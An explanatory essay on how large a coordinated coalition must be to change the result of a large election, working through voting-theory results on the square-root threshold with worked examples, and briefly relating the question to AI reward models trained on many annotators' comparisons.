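# How large a coalition must be to change a large election, and whether the answer holds for AI trained on mass feedback

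## What it means for a coalition to change an election

In voting theory, a coalition is a set of voters who choose their votes together. If n people vote independently and are evenly divided between the options, a coalition needs roughly √n members to change the result. A coalition much smaller than √n almost never changes the result, and one much larger almost always can. With a million voters, √n is 1,000, so a coalition of ten would hardly ever matter, while one of 20,000, or 2 per cent of the electorate, would nearly always be able to change the result. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved a version of this in 2007, and *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) restates it for a coalition that adds its votes to those of n other people. Independence and an even split are strong assumptions, and the threshold changes if voters copy each other or lean towards one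 option.

The belief that small groups have little influence is much older than the theorems. Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, quotes Condorcet, who wrote in 1785 that with a great many voters "each voter's influence is very small". How small depends on what influence means, and researchers have defined it in several ways. The question now also applies to AI, because companies train AI systems on the judgements of many people, and an organised group among them might try to steer the outcome.

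### One profile and four voting rules

Suppose nine residents of a town must choose between a library, a park and a rink, and each ranks all three.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Library | Rink | Park |
| 3 | Park | Rink | Library |
| 2 | Rink | Park | Library |

A profile is the full list of everyone's votes in one election. Here there are n = 9 voters and m = 3 options. A voting rule picks a winner for every possible profile, so it needs a way to break ties. The town breaks ties alphabetically, so Library wins a tie with Park, and Park wins a tie with Rink.

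Plurality, Borda and veto are scoring rules, which give each option points for its rank on each ballot and elect the option with the most points. Plurality gives one point to each voter's first choice. With m options, the Borda rule gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0, so with three options the points are 2, 1 and 0. Veto, which many papers call antiplurality, gives one point to every option on a ballot except the one ranked last. Instant-runoff voting, which some papers call single transferable vote, instead removes the option with the fewest first places, passes those ballots on to the next choice, and repeats.

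| Rule | Library | Park | Rink | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 4 | 3 | 2 | Library |
| Borda | 8 | 8 | 11 | Rink |
| Veto | 4 | 5 | 9 | Rink |
| Instant-runoff, final round | 4 | 5 | out | Park |

The four rules produce three different winners from the same nine opinions. But they all belong to a large family called the generalized scoring rules, in which the winner depends only on how certain sums over the ballots compare with each other. (For instant-runoff voting, the sums are the first-place totals among each possible set of surviving options.) Most of the theorems about coalitions hold for the whole family, which includes almost every rule in common use.

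### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that essentially no voting rule prevents strategic voting. If a rule doesn't use chance and at least three options can win, then either one voter dictates every result or, for some combination of voters' rankings, a single voter can get a winner she prefers by misreporting her own.

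The town's profile is not one of these under plurality. If one Rink supporter votes for Park instead, Library and Park tie at 4 and Library wins the tie. But if one of the two Rink supporters had supported Park instead, honest votes would have produced that same tie and Library would have won. The remaining Rink supporter could then have elected Park, her second choice, by voting for it. Theorists call voting this way "manipulation". *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses the word as a technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences, though it adds that there are reasons to find the practice undesirable.

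The theorem guarantees that a vulnerable profile exists. Nine voters with six possible rankings each can produce about ten million profiles, and the theorem holds whether a handful of them are vulnerable or half. Xia recalls that the economist Prasanta Pattanaik observed soon after the discovery that the mere possibility of strategic voting need not worry anyone much if it is very unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians later found a general minimum for how often profiles are vulnerable, for rules that are not close to dictatorships and voters who pick rankings at random. But the minimum that Xia reports for a lone voter is of the order of 1/n⁶⁷, where n is the number of voters. For a thousand voters, that is a decimal point followed by some two hundred zeros, which is too small to settle more than very little about real elections. Estimating how often a coalition can matter requires specifying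 how the votes come about and what "matter" means.

### Four kinds of power

Under plurality, Library wins by 4 votes to 3 to 2. The nine voters can form 36 coalitions of two, and what each can achieve depends on which options its members honestly support.

| Favourites of the two members | Pairs | Can change the winner | Can elect any option | Can get a winner both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
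| Library and Library | 6 | yes | yes | no |
| Library and Park | 12 | yes | yes | no |
| Library and Rink | 8 | yes | no | no |
| Park and Park | 3 | no | no | no |
| Park and Rink | 6 | no | no | no |
| Rink and Rink | 1 | yes | no | yes |

Changing the winner is the weakest of these achievements, and 27 of the 36 pairs can do it. Only 18 pairs can elect whichever option they like. Two Library supporters can, because the other seven ballots leave Library on 2, Park on 3 and Rink on 2, so their two votes can put any of the three first. The two Rink supporters can elect Park but not Rink, which already has both their votes and still comes last. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2018), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, call a coalition that can elect any option all-powerful, and one that cannot change the result powerless.

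The last column adds motive. Coalitional manipulation, in Xia's definition, happens when voters misreport their preferences together and get a winner each of them prefers to the honest winner. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy (2020), in *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules*, define it in much the same way: the winner changes and every member is happy about it. Only one pair in the town qualifies. The two Rink supporters like Park better than Library, so both gain by voting for Park, which then wins by 5 to 4. (Usage is not uniform. Mossel and colleagues apply the term to a given group that tries to make a given candidate win, whatever its members' real preferences.)

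The margin of victory is the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently, whether or not they would want to. In the town it is 1, because Park would have won by 4 votes to 3 if one Library supporter had voted for it. The smallest coalition with both the motive and the power to change the winner has two members. The margin of victory can never exceed the size of the smallest willing coalition, because that coalition must also be able to change the winner. Since the margin doesn't depend on motive, it is useful for judging accidents as well as plots. Mossel and colleagues mention election audits, where officials need to know whether a software or hardware fault could have produced the wrong winner.

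### Power without the wish to use it

Under the Borda rule, one voter has the power to change the result but no motive at all to do so. Rink wins with 11 points, and Library and Park have 8 each. One Rink supporter could change the winner alone by submitting the ranking Library, Park, Rink, which would give Library 10 points, Rink 9 and Park 8. The margin of victory is therefore again 1, but she would be replacing her first choice with her last.

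Some voters do want a different winner, but no coalition of them, of any size, can improve on the honest result. The four Library supporters already give Library the maximum points, so they can only move Rink to last place, which gives Park the points Rink loses. If all four do this, Park, the option they like least, wins with 12 points. Likewise, if the three Park supporters move Rink to last place, Library, their least favorite, wins with 11.

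The effect seen with nine voters persists in very large elections, at least under some rules. Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, studied voters who pick their rankings at random. They found that under veto with three options, a willing coalition of any size can change the result in only about half of elections. Voters who prefer the runner-up to the winner cannot be ranking the runner-up last, so they already give it a point each. They can withhold points from the winner, but every point withheld goes to the third option. Under every other scoring rule, the proportion of elections that no willing coalition can change shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. A claim that a coalition "can change the result" may therefore be true if it refers to power but false if it refers to manipulation.

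### A given coalition or any coalition

Someone who has recruited two particular neighbours wants to know whether those two can change the result, while an auditor wants to know whether there is any pair of ballots that could have changed it. In the town, under plurality, at least one pair could have. The recruiter's answer depends on the neighbours, because two Park supporters cannot change the result but two Library supporters can decide it.

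Mossel and colleagues keep the two questions apart by defining four probabilities. Two are the probabilities that a specific coalition of a given size can change the outcome and that it can elect any candidate. The other two are the probabilities that at least one coalition of that size can do each of these. The probability for a specific coalition is never higher than the probability that at least one coalition of its size has the same power, and electing any candidate is never more likely than changing the outcome. When all voters draw their rankings at random in the same way, the recruiter's choice of voters doesn't matter, and the probability for a specific coalition equals the average share of coalitions of its size that have the power. In the town, that share is 27 in 36 for changing the winner. Margin of victory belongs with the auditor's question of whether any such coalition exists,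 because it doesn't specify which voters are in the coalition.

Authors also differ on whether the coalition consists of people already among the n voters, who change their ballots, or of extra voters added to the n. In an election with two options, the lead is the winner's votes minus the loser's votes. Each vote added for the loser reduces the lead by one, so a bloc of added votes must exceed the lead to change the result. Each voter who switches from the winner to the loser reduces it by two. The number of people needed can therefore differ by a factor of two between papers that otherwise agree, but this doesn't change how the number grows with n.

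### Random voters and the size of a typical lead

Calculations of how often coalitions succeed usually start from impartial culture, a model in which every voter independently draws a ranking of the options and all rankings are equally likely. With three options, each of the six rankings has probability 1/6. With two options, the model is equivalent to n people each tossing a fair coin.

Xia notes that researchers have widely criticised the impartial culture model as unrealistic, and it is, because real voters read the same newspapers and don't form their preferences independently. Mossel and colleagues defend its use for a limited purpose. Some theorists had hoped that good voting rules might be hard to manipulate on average for any sufficiently varied population of voters. A proof that manipulation is easy under impartial culture defeats that hope, but it doesn't show that the same numbers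 apply to an actual election.

The coin tosses show where the square root comes from. Count each head as +1 and each tail as −1 and add up all n tosses. The total is heads minus tails, and its size is the lead. On average the total is zero, since heads and tails are equally likely, but in any one run it will usually miss zero by some amount. To measure the typical miss, square the total:

(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)² = (X₁² + … + Xₙ²) + (all products of two different tosses)

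Each square equals 1, so the squares add up to n. Each product of two different tosses is as likely to be −1 as +1, because the tosses are independent, so the products average zero. The average squared total is therefore n. Its square root, √n, is the standard deviation, which measures how far a random quantity typically lies from its average. For 100 tosses it is 10, and for a million it is 1,000. When there are many tosses, the total lies within one standard deviation of its average about 68 per cent of the time and within two about 95 per cent of the time. Ten added votes could overturn the result in fewer than 1 per cent of million-voter elections of this kind. A lead of twenty thousand would be twenty standard deviations from the average, which for practical purposes never happens.

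The scale stays the same with three or more options, though the details differ. Pritchard and Wilson show that under impartial culture and any scoring rule, the options' scores are of order n, while the differences between them are of order √n. Most large elections in the model are therefore close, although exact ties become rarer as n grows.

Phrases such as "much smaller than √n" have a precise meaning in this literature. B is the size of the coalition, which grows with n according to some formula.

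| In words | In symbols | What happens to B/√n as n grows | Example | B for a million voters | B for a trillion voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is much smaller than √n | B = o(√n) | falls towards 0 | n^(1/3) | 100 | 10,000 |
| B is of the order of √n | B = Θ(√n) | stays between two fixed positive numbers | 3√n | 3,000 | 3,000,000 |
| B is much larger than √n | B = ω(√n) | grows without limit | n^(2/3) | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

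A related symbol, B = O(√n), means only that B is at most some fixed multiple of √n. All of these symbols describe what happens as elections grow without limit. They don't define whether a coalition of 300 is "much smaller" than 1,000 in a single election with a million voters, and a theorem in this notation doesn't give the probability that such a coalition changes the result. Finding that probability requires a calculation at the coalition's actual multiple of √n, which here is 0.3.

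### Comparisons of AI answers as votes

Training a language model on human feedback is much like holding an election. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that scores every answer, so that its scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible, and they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. When annotators disagree, a single score per answer cannot suit them all, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that fitting the model then becomes a way of aggregating preferences as well as a statistical estimate. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) defines the procedure as a voting rule that takes one set of comparisons from each voter and returns a reward function that ranks the answers. The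 closest counterpart to an evenly divided electorate is a contested comparison, a pair of answers on which honest annotators split nearly half and half.

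## Proofs for independent and evenly divided voters

### Two options and a million coin tosses

Suppose a million people choose between two options by tossing fair coins, and a bloc of extra voters then all vote for the same option. The bloc can make either option win if it is larger than the lead, which has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random quantities of limited size approximately follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. The lead is such a sum, so areas under the curve give the approximate chance that it is smaller than a given bloc.

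| Size of the bloc | Multiple of √n | Can decide the result either way | Gets the result it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 8% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 68% | 84% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 95% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The last column is higher because a bloc can get the result it wants without deciding it. In about 32 per cent of elections the lead is too large for a bloc of 1,000 to overturn, but half of those leads favour the option that the bloc supports. The bloc therefore gets its way in 68 + 16 = 84 per cent of elections. A bloc of 100 gets its way in 54 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent in which its option would win without its votes.

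For small blocs, simple counting gives the same answer without the bell curve. The chance of an exact tie among n voters, when n is even, is the number of ways to choose n/2 of them divided by 2ⁿ. Stirling's approximation for factorials turns this into √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.08 per cent for a million voters. Other results close to a tie are almost equally likely. With an even number of voters the lead is always an even number, so a bloc of 100 can reverse any result from 98 votes ahead to 98 votes behind. There are 99 of these, and 99 × 0.08 per cent is about 8 per cent. In general, the chance that a small bloc can decide the result is

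B × √(2/(πn)) ≈ 0.8 × B/√n.

Each of the first members adds about 0.08 percentage points to the share of elections the bloc can decide. Later members add less, because large leads are rarer than small ones. A bloc of 1,000 can therefore decide 68 per cent of elections, rather than the 80 per cent it could decide if every member added as much as the first.

The percentages in the table depend only on the ratio of B to √n. To be able to decide 99.7 per cent of elections, a bloc needs 300 members among 10,000 voters, 3,000 among a million, and 30,000 among 100 million. The required share of the electorate therefore falls from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

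Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, analysed this situation in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). He considered a resolute bloc, whose members always vote together, under simple majority rule with no abstentions. Everyone outside the bloc votes yes or no independently and with equal probability. The bloc's power is the probability that the others divide closely enough for its votes to decide the result. The third column of the table gives this probability.

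Members of a resolute bloc already agree on how to vote. If members disagree and settle the bloc's vote by an internal majority, a bigger bloc is more likely to decide the election, but each member is less likely to decide the bloc's vote. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculated that, under a simple model, a bloc of about 1.4√n voters, or 1,400 among a million, gives each member the best chance of deciding the election. A member of such a bloc has about a 2.1 per cent chance of swinging the internal vote, and the bloc has about an 84 per cent chance of swinging the election, so her overall chance of deciding the election is 1.8 per cent, compared with 0.08 per cent if she votes alone. In a bloc of 10,000, her chance falls to 0.8 per cent. Gelman also found that when voters' preferences differ, such coalitions form only if the electorate is roughly balanced politically.

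### Early results for small groups

With three or more options, a coalition has to consider which rival to help and which to hurt, and Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem guarantees that manipulation is sometimes possible. In the late 1970s, economists began to ask whether such manipulation becomes rare in large electorates. Pazner and Wesley showed in 1978 that it does under plurality. In *A note on manipulability of large voting schemes* (1979), Peleg proved that a broad class of rules based on where ballots rank each option is asymptotically nonmanipulable, meaning that successful manipulation becomes vanishingly rare as the electorate grows.

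Baharad and Neeman (2002), in *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules*, generalised Peleg's result and showed how fast the probability of manipulation falls. Under any scoring rule, the probability that a coalition of fixed size can manipulate an election with n voters falls in proportion to 1/√n. Their proof relies on the fact that a coalition of B voters can reverse the order of two options only if their total scores differ by at most B times the gap between the points for first and last place. This limit stays the same as n grows, but the random difference between the totals spreads out in proportion to √n, so it becomes less likely to fall within the limit.

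Baharad and Neeman also calculated exact numbers for the Borda rule with three options and a single manipulator, counting the profiles in which she could reverse a given pair of options. She can do so in 16.5 per cent of profiles when there are ten other voters and in 7.9 per cent when there are fifty. By the formula, multiplying the electorate by five should divide the probability by √5, or about 2.2. The actual figure is 2.1, so the formula is already fairly accurate for a committee. They conclude that if working out how to manipulate took even a little effort, that would deter people in large groups. They add that their calculation assumes manipulators know how everyone else will vote, and that success would be rarer still without this knowledge.

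Their proof allows neighbouring voters to resemble each other, as long as the resemblance fades quickly with distance and every voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. This correlation changes the size of a typical lead, but the lead still grows with the square root of the number of voters. In one of their numerical examples, the correlation halves with each step along the line of voters, and the standard deviation of the total is about 1.7 times what it would be under independence.

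For plurality, the true probability is not much lower than the upper limit. Xia credits the mathematician Arkadii Slinko with proving that, under impartial culture, a lone voter's chance of being able to manipulate is at least a fixed multiple of 1/√n. In *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, Pritchard and Slinko compared scoring rules by the average threshold size of a coalition in a large electorate. The Borda rule has the highest average threshold when there are three or four options. With five or more, the scoring rule with the highest average threshold is one in which each voter approves about half of the options.

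### Ruling out small coalitions

The early results mostly concern groups whose size stays fixed as the electorate grows. Procaccia and Rosenschein, in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, let the coalition grow too, and found that what it can do changes when its size is around the square root of the number of voters. They were investigating whether manipulations are computationally hard to work out in typical elections, and found that the coalition's size alone usually determines whether it can change the outcome.

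Procaccia and Rosenschein consider a scoring rule that gives α₁ points for first place, α₂ for second, and so on down to αₘ for last. The number of options m stays fixed while the number of honest voters n grows. A coalition of B additional voters sees all the honest ballots and then casts its own. They call an election closed if the same option wins whatever the coalition does, and open otherwise.

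Their first lemma shows that a coalition of B members cannot change the winner if one option leads every other by more than α₁B points on the honest ballots, where α₁ is the number of points for first place. Each member can narrow the gap by at most α₁ points, by ranking a rival first and the leader last, so B members can narrow it by at most α₁B. Under Borda with three options, first place is worth 2 points, so a coalition of ten cannot overturn a lead of 21.

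It remains to show that smaller leads are rare, and for this they make two assumptions about the honest voters:

- The voters choose their ballots independently of each other.
- For every voter and every pair of options, the difference between the points that the voter gives the two options has a variance greater than some fixed positive number d.

The second assumption requires every voter to be unpredictable to some minimum degree. Under Borda, a voter who is certain to rank the library exactly one place above the park would violate it, because the difference in points would always be 1. Voters can otherwise differ widely, and they don't have to be evenly divided.

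For any two options, let Xᵢ be the points voter i gives the first minus the points she gives the second. The difference between the two total scores is X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ. Because the voters are independent, the variance of this sum is the sum of the individual variances, which is more than dn, so its standard deviation is more than √(dn). The coalition can reverse the pair's order only if the sum lies between 0 and α₁B. That interval is less than α₁B/√(dn) standard deviations wide.

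By the central limit theorem, the chance that the sum lands in the window is approximately the area under the normal curve above it. The curve is never higher than about 0.4, which Procaccia and Rosenschein round up to 1, so the area is at most the width of the window. There are m(m − 1) ways to choose a leader and a rival. Adding up their chances gives, for large n,

Pr(the coalition can change the result) ≤ m(m − 1) × α₁B/√(dn).

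Everything on the right except B and n is constant. If B is much smaller than √n, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and the coalition is almost always powerless.

For example, under Borda with three options and impartial culture, any two options are one place apart in four of the six rankings and two places apart in the other two. The difference between the scores one voter gives them therefore has a variance of (4 × 1 + 2 × 4)/6 = 2. With a million voters, the difference between the two options' total scores has a standard deviation of about 1,414 points.

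| Size of the coalition | Upper limit from the proof | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 85% | 16% |
| 1,000 | no information (above 100%) | higher still |

The limit is several times too high, partly because the proof rounds up the height of the curve and counts near-ties between options that are not in the lead. This excess doesn't affect a theorem about growing electorates, but it would matter a great deal to someone using the formula to decide whether a coalition of 100 poses a risk in an actual election.

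The proof assumes that every voter is unpredictable, but it uses this only to show that the variances add up to at least dn, so a weaker assumption would do. If half the voters were partisans whose votes were certain, the variances of the other half would still add up to at least dn/2, and the result would still scale with √n, with a different constant. Independence is much harder to do without. If large numbers of voters follow the same cue, the variance of the total is no longer the sum of the individual variances, and the lead can be far larger than √n.

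### What a larger coalition can do

Showing that a large coalition has power takes more than showing that leads are small, because the coalition must also have a way of casting its votes that works. Procaccia and Rosenschein's second lemma supplies one. To elect a particular option, every member ranks it first, and the members take turns in ranking each of the other options last. Each rival then comes last on at least about B/(m − 1) of the coalition's ballots, and on the remaining ballots it never gets more points than the chosen option. The chosen option therefore gains at least

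B × (α₁ − αₘ)/(2m)

points on every rival, provided that the coalition has at least m members. If a group of leading options are all within this distance of each other, the coalition can elect whichever of them it likes. With three options and the Borda rule, a coalition of 20,000 is sure to be able to make up a deficit of about 6,700 points.

The theorem for larger coalitions applies when B is much larger than √n but still much smaller than n. Here Procaccia and Rosenschein assume that the honest voters are independent, as before, and also that they all draw their ballots from the same probability distribution. The result depends on how many options share the highest expected score, which is the average number of points that an option receives from a randomly drawn ballot:

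- If at least two options tie for the highest expected score, the coalition can almost always change the result.
- If one option has a higher expected score than all the others, the coalition is almost always powerless.

So a coalition much larger than √n has power over the result only when the electorate is, on average, undecided between two or more front-runners. The theorem for small coalitions has no such condition.

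For the proof, Procaccia and Rosenschein replace the central limit theorem with the Chernoff bound, which limits the chance that a sum of independent quantities from the same distribution strays far from its expected value. If each quantity lies within a fixed range, the chance that a sum of n of them exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most e^(−ct²/n), where c depends on the width of the range. When two options have the same expected score, the expected difference between their totals is zero. The coalition can make up any deficit smaller than some fixed multiple of B, so it fails only if the actual difference is at least that large. Substituting this for t gives a probability of failure of at most a constant times

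e^(−cB²/n),

with a different constant c. The exponent contains the square of B/√n. As that ratio grows, the probability of failure shrinks extremely fast.

The constants again make the guarantee cautious. For a million voters under impartial culture, with the Borda rule and three options, the inequality in the proof gives no useful bound for a coalition of 10,000. For 20,000 it guarantees power over the result in at least 97.7 per cent of elections, and for 30,000 in more than 99.99 per cent. In the coin-tossing calculation with two options, 3,000 voters were enough to reach 99.7 per cent. The proof shows that coalitions of this order succeed, but it gives a poor estimate of the smallest coalition that would.

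If an option's expected score is below the highest, the gap grows in proportion to n. The coalition is much smaller than n, so it cannot close the gap, and the Chernoff bound shows that random variation is very unlikely to close it either. Procaccia and Rosenschein therefore show that, with probability approaching 1, the coalition can elect any option that ties for the highest expected score and no other. If two of five options tie for the highest, the coalition can elect either of those two. It can elect any of the five only if all five tie, as they do under impartial culture.

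With two options, a tie in expected score means that each voter is exactly as likely to choose one as the other. If each of a million voters instead has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the first, its expected lead is 20,000 votes, and a bloc of 3,000 is practically certain to fail. A model that Procaccia and Rosenschein take from Condorcet shows how easily this condition fails. In this model, there is a correct ranking of the options, and q, which lies between one half and 1, measures how strongly voters tend to agree with it on any pair. When q is exactly one half, all rankings are equally likely, every option ties, and a coalition much larger than √n can elect any of them. For any fixed q above one half, under plurality or Borda, the option at the top of the correct ranking alone has the highest expected score, and the same coalition becomes powerless as the number of voters grows.

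The theorems do not cover two ranges of coalition size. The first is coalitions that make up a fixed share of the electorate. Procaccia and Rosenschein set these aside because they think such a coalition can usually do whatever it likes, but a coalition of 1 per cent cannot overcome an expected lead of 10 per cent. The second is coalitions of the order of √n, for which their procedure returns only a question mark. They suspected that any elections that are typically hard to manipulate would be found there.

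### Rules beyond points for rank

Procaccia and Rosenschein proved their results only for scoring rules. They expected similar results for all other important voting rules, but the square root cannot apply to every possible rule. Baharad and Neeman describe an exception with three options and an odd number of voters. If one option beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, the rule elects that option, called the Condorcet winner. Otherwise the majorities run in a circle. For example, the library might beat the park, the park beat the rink, and the rink beat the library. In any such circle, the rule elects the library if an even number of ballots rank it first, and the park otherwise. A single voter can change whether that number is even or odd, however large the electorate. Under impartial culture, such circles occur in about 8.8 per cent of large elections, so a lone manipulator's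 chance of success does not approach zero as the electorate grows.

Generalized scoring rules, which Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer introduced in *Generalized Scoring Rules and the Frequency of Coalitional Manipulability* (2008), exclude devices of this kind. The outcome under such a rule depends only on the order of certain totals, and that order does not show whether any total is odd or even.

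Instant-runoff voting belongs to the family even though it proceeds in rounds. With three options there are nine totals, three for the first round and two for each of the three possible final rounds. In each round, a ballot adds 1 to the total of its highest-ranked remaining option and 0 to the others. The totals for the nine residents choosing between a library, a park and a rink are as follows.

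| Options still in the race | Library | Park | Rink |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Library and Park | 4 | 5 | – |
| Library and Rink | 4 | – | 5 |
| Park and Rink | – | 3 | 6 |

A ballot that ranks the library first, the rink second and the park last adds 1 to the library's total in each of the first three rows and 1 to the rink's total in the last. The rink has the smallest total in the first row, so it is eliminated, and the row for the library and the park decides the winner. The park wins that row by 5 to 4. The other two rows don't affect the result here, but one of them would have decided it if a different option had come last in the first round.

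Xia uses an equivalent definition of generalized scoring rules that makes the connection with the earlier proofs easier to see. It replaces each comparison of two totals with the sign of their difference, which can be positive, negative or zero. Under Borda, a ballot contributes 2 to the difference between the library's total and the park's if it ranks the library two places higher, and 1 if it ranks the library one place higher. If it ranks the park higher, it contributes −2 or −1. In the town, these contributions sum to 4 × 2 − 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, a tie. Every generalized scoring rule can be written as a fixed number of such sums and a list that assigns a winner to each combination of their signs.

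Each sum has one term of limited size per voter. If the voters are independent and unpredictable enough, the sum is usually at least on the order of √n away from zero, and each coalition member can move it by only a limited amount. A coalition much smaller than √n will therefore rarely change the sign of any sum, and the winner changes only if a sign does. This is the same central limit argument as before, applied to the new rule's sums instead of differences between scores.

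When all the sums have an expected value of zero, as they do for common rules under impartial culture, the honest voters contribute an amount of order √n to each sum. A coalition much larger than √n can contribute far more, so its votes can determine the signs of the sums. It can therefore elect any option that could win by a clear margin in an election held only among its members.

Xia and Conitzer state their rates for a coalition whose size is a power of the number of voters, n^p. If p is less than one half, and under certain natural assumptions, the probability that the coalition can manipulate a random profile is at most of order n^(p − 1/2). If p is greater than one half and the coalition is still much smaller than n, then under another set of assumptions the probability that it can elect any possible winner is

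1 − O(e^(−Ω(n^(2p − 1)))).

The symbol Ω here means "at least some fixed positive multiple of". Common rules satisfy both sets of assumptions when all rankings are equally likely. The second rate is the same as Procaccia and Rosenschein's, because B²/n equals n^(2p − 1) when B is n^p.

As elections grow, small coalitions lose their influence slowly, while large ones approach certain success very quickly. When the electorate grows from a million to a trillion, the maximum chance of success for a coalition of size n^(1/3) falls tenfold, from a constant times 0.1 to the same constant times 0.01. For a coalition of size n^(2/3), the same growth multiplies the exponent by 100.

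Xia later removed the restriction to powers of n. He proved that, for independent voters and every generalized scoring rule, the probability that some coalition of size B can manipulate the election is at most of order B/√n. The same bound holds for the probability that some coalition of that size can change the winner, regardless of motive. For many common rules under impartial culture, the probability of manipulation is also at least of order B/√n, so each additional manipulator adds roughly 1/√n to it, up to a constant, until the coalition approaches √n. The first members of a bloc in the coin-tossing election contribute in the same way.

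More ambitious goals are much harder for a small coalition. Xia considered coalitions whose members want the losing option to win, under scoring rules other than veto with at least three options. A coalition of B voters, with B up to √n, then succeeds with probability of order (B/√n)^(m − 1), because all m − 1 other options must be close enough for it to overtake. With 100 manipulators among a million voters, B/√n is 0.1, so the chance of success is of order 0.01 with three options and 0.0001 with five.

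## Proofs for coalitions close to the square root

Procaccia and Rosenschein's theorems don't cover coalitions of size B = c√n, where c is a fixed number. In an electorate of a million, c = 0.5 means 500 people and c = 3 means 3,000.

When there are two options and voters choose by coin toss, the normal curve gives the chance that a particular coalition of c√n voters decides the result, for every c. The chance that some group of c√n voters could have changed the result is higher, because the group's members can all be supporters of the winner, and each one who switches cuts the lead by two.

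| c | Coalition among a million voters | A particular coalition can change the result | At least one coalition can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 8% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 38% | 68% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 68% | 95% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 95% | 99.99% |

Both columns rise gradually, with no sudden change at c = 1. Mossel and colleagues (2013) proved that the rise is just as gradual under almost every common voting rule, with any fixed number of options.

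### Four assumptions

Mossel and colleagues assume the following:

- The number of options m stays fixed as the electorate grows.
- The voting rule is anonymous, so the winner depends only on how many voters submit each ranking and not on who they are.
- Voters draw their rankings independently from the same probability distribution, and every ranking has a probability of at least some fixed positive number δ.
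- Every option wins with a probability of at least some fixed positive number ε, however large the electorate.

The last assumption excludes electorates that lean towards one option, because the other options' chances of winning would shrink to zero as n grew. Impartial culture satisfies all four assumptions under any common rule. With three options, δ is 1/6 and ε is about 1/3.

The third assumption can be loosened a little. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from left to right, the options stand at equal intervals along it, and everyone prefers nearer options to more distant ones. Some rankings then never occur, such as those that place both ends of the line above the middle. Mossel and colleagues state that their methods still work in this case, with different constants. The methods still require independence, which they describe as a restrictive assumption.

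### A coalition large enough to elect anyone

Their first theorem concerns large values of c. For any probability of failure η, such as 10 per cent, there is a value of c for which a particular coalition of c√n voters can elect whichever option it likes with a probability of at least 1 − η, in an electorate of any size. The theorem covers every anonymous rule that meets the assumptions, including those that are not generalized scoring rules.

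A profile's distance from a victory for one option, such as the library, is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for that option to win. Changing one ballot changes this distance by at most one, so McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of the Chernoff bound, applies. It implies that the distance is rarely more than a few multiples of √n from its average. Since the library wins in at least a share ε of elections, and the distance in those is zero, the average can be at most a few multiples of √n. The same holds for every other option, so almost every profile is within a few multiples of √n ballots of a victory for each option.

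Those ballots might belong to people outside the coalition, but the rule is anonymous, so only their rankings matter. If the library would win after 500 voters switched from one ranking to another, it would also win if any other 500 voters with the first ranking made the same switch instead. The coalition can therefore make the change itself if it has enough members with each ranking. Every ranking has a probability of at least δ, so a sufficiently large coalition almost certainly has enough.

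Combining the two steps gives an explicit value that is always large enough, where ln is the natural logarithm:

c = (4/δ) × ln(2m!/η) × [√ln(2m/η) + √ln(2/ε)].

For three options under impartial culture and a 10 per cent chance of failure, this is

24 × 4.79 × (2.02 + 1.34) ≈ 386.

With a million voters, the theorem therefore guarantees that a coalition of about 386,000, or 39 per cent of the electorate, will succeed with 90 per cent probability. With fewer than about 149,000 voters, the formula gives a coalition larger than the electorate. The required share falls below 1 per cent only when there are about 1.5 billion voters.

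Under plurality, a coalition can elect any option if it is larger than the gap between the first and last options among the other voters. With three options and a million voters, the normal approximation puts that gap below about 1,700 votes in 90 per cent of elections. The theorem proves that the coalition size needed grows no faster than √n, but its constant is more than 200 times too large to estimate that size.

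Most of the excess comes from the second step of the proof. The first step shows that almost every profile is within about 3,360 ballots of a victory for each option. The second multiplies this number by 115 so that the coalition will include enough people with each of the six rankings. The multiplier is so large because it must work even in tiny electorates, where a small group could easily lack one of the rankings. A random group of only 21,000 people has a 95 per cent chance of including at least 3,360 people with each ranking.

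### Why there is no jump

The second theorem covers every value of c, but only for generalized scoring rules. The restriction excludes rules that depend on remainders, like Baharad and Neeman's odd-or-even rule. Mossel and colleagues give a more extreme example, an anonymous rule under which any single voter can always elect any option.

For generalized scoring rules, the theorem establishes three facts about the chance that a coalition of c√n voters succeeds:

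- As the electorate grows, the chance settles at a limit that depends on c.
- The limit is at most a constant times c, so it approaches zero as c does.
- For every positive c, however large, the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1, and it changes smoothly as c changes.

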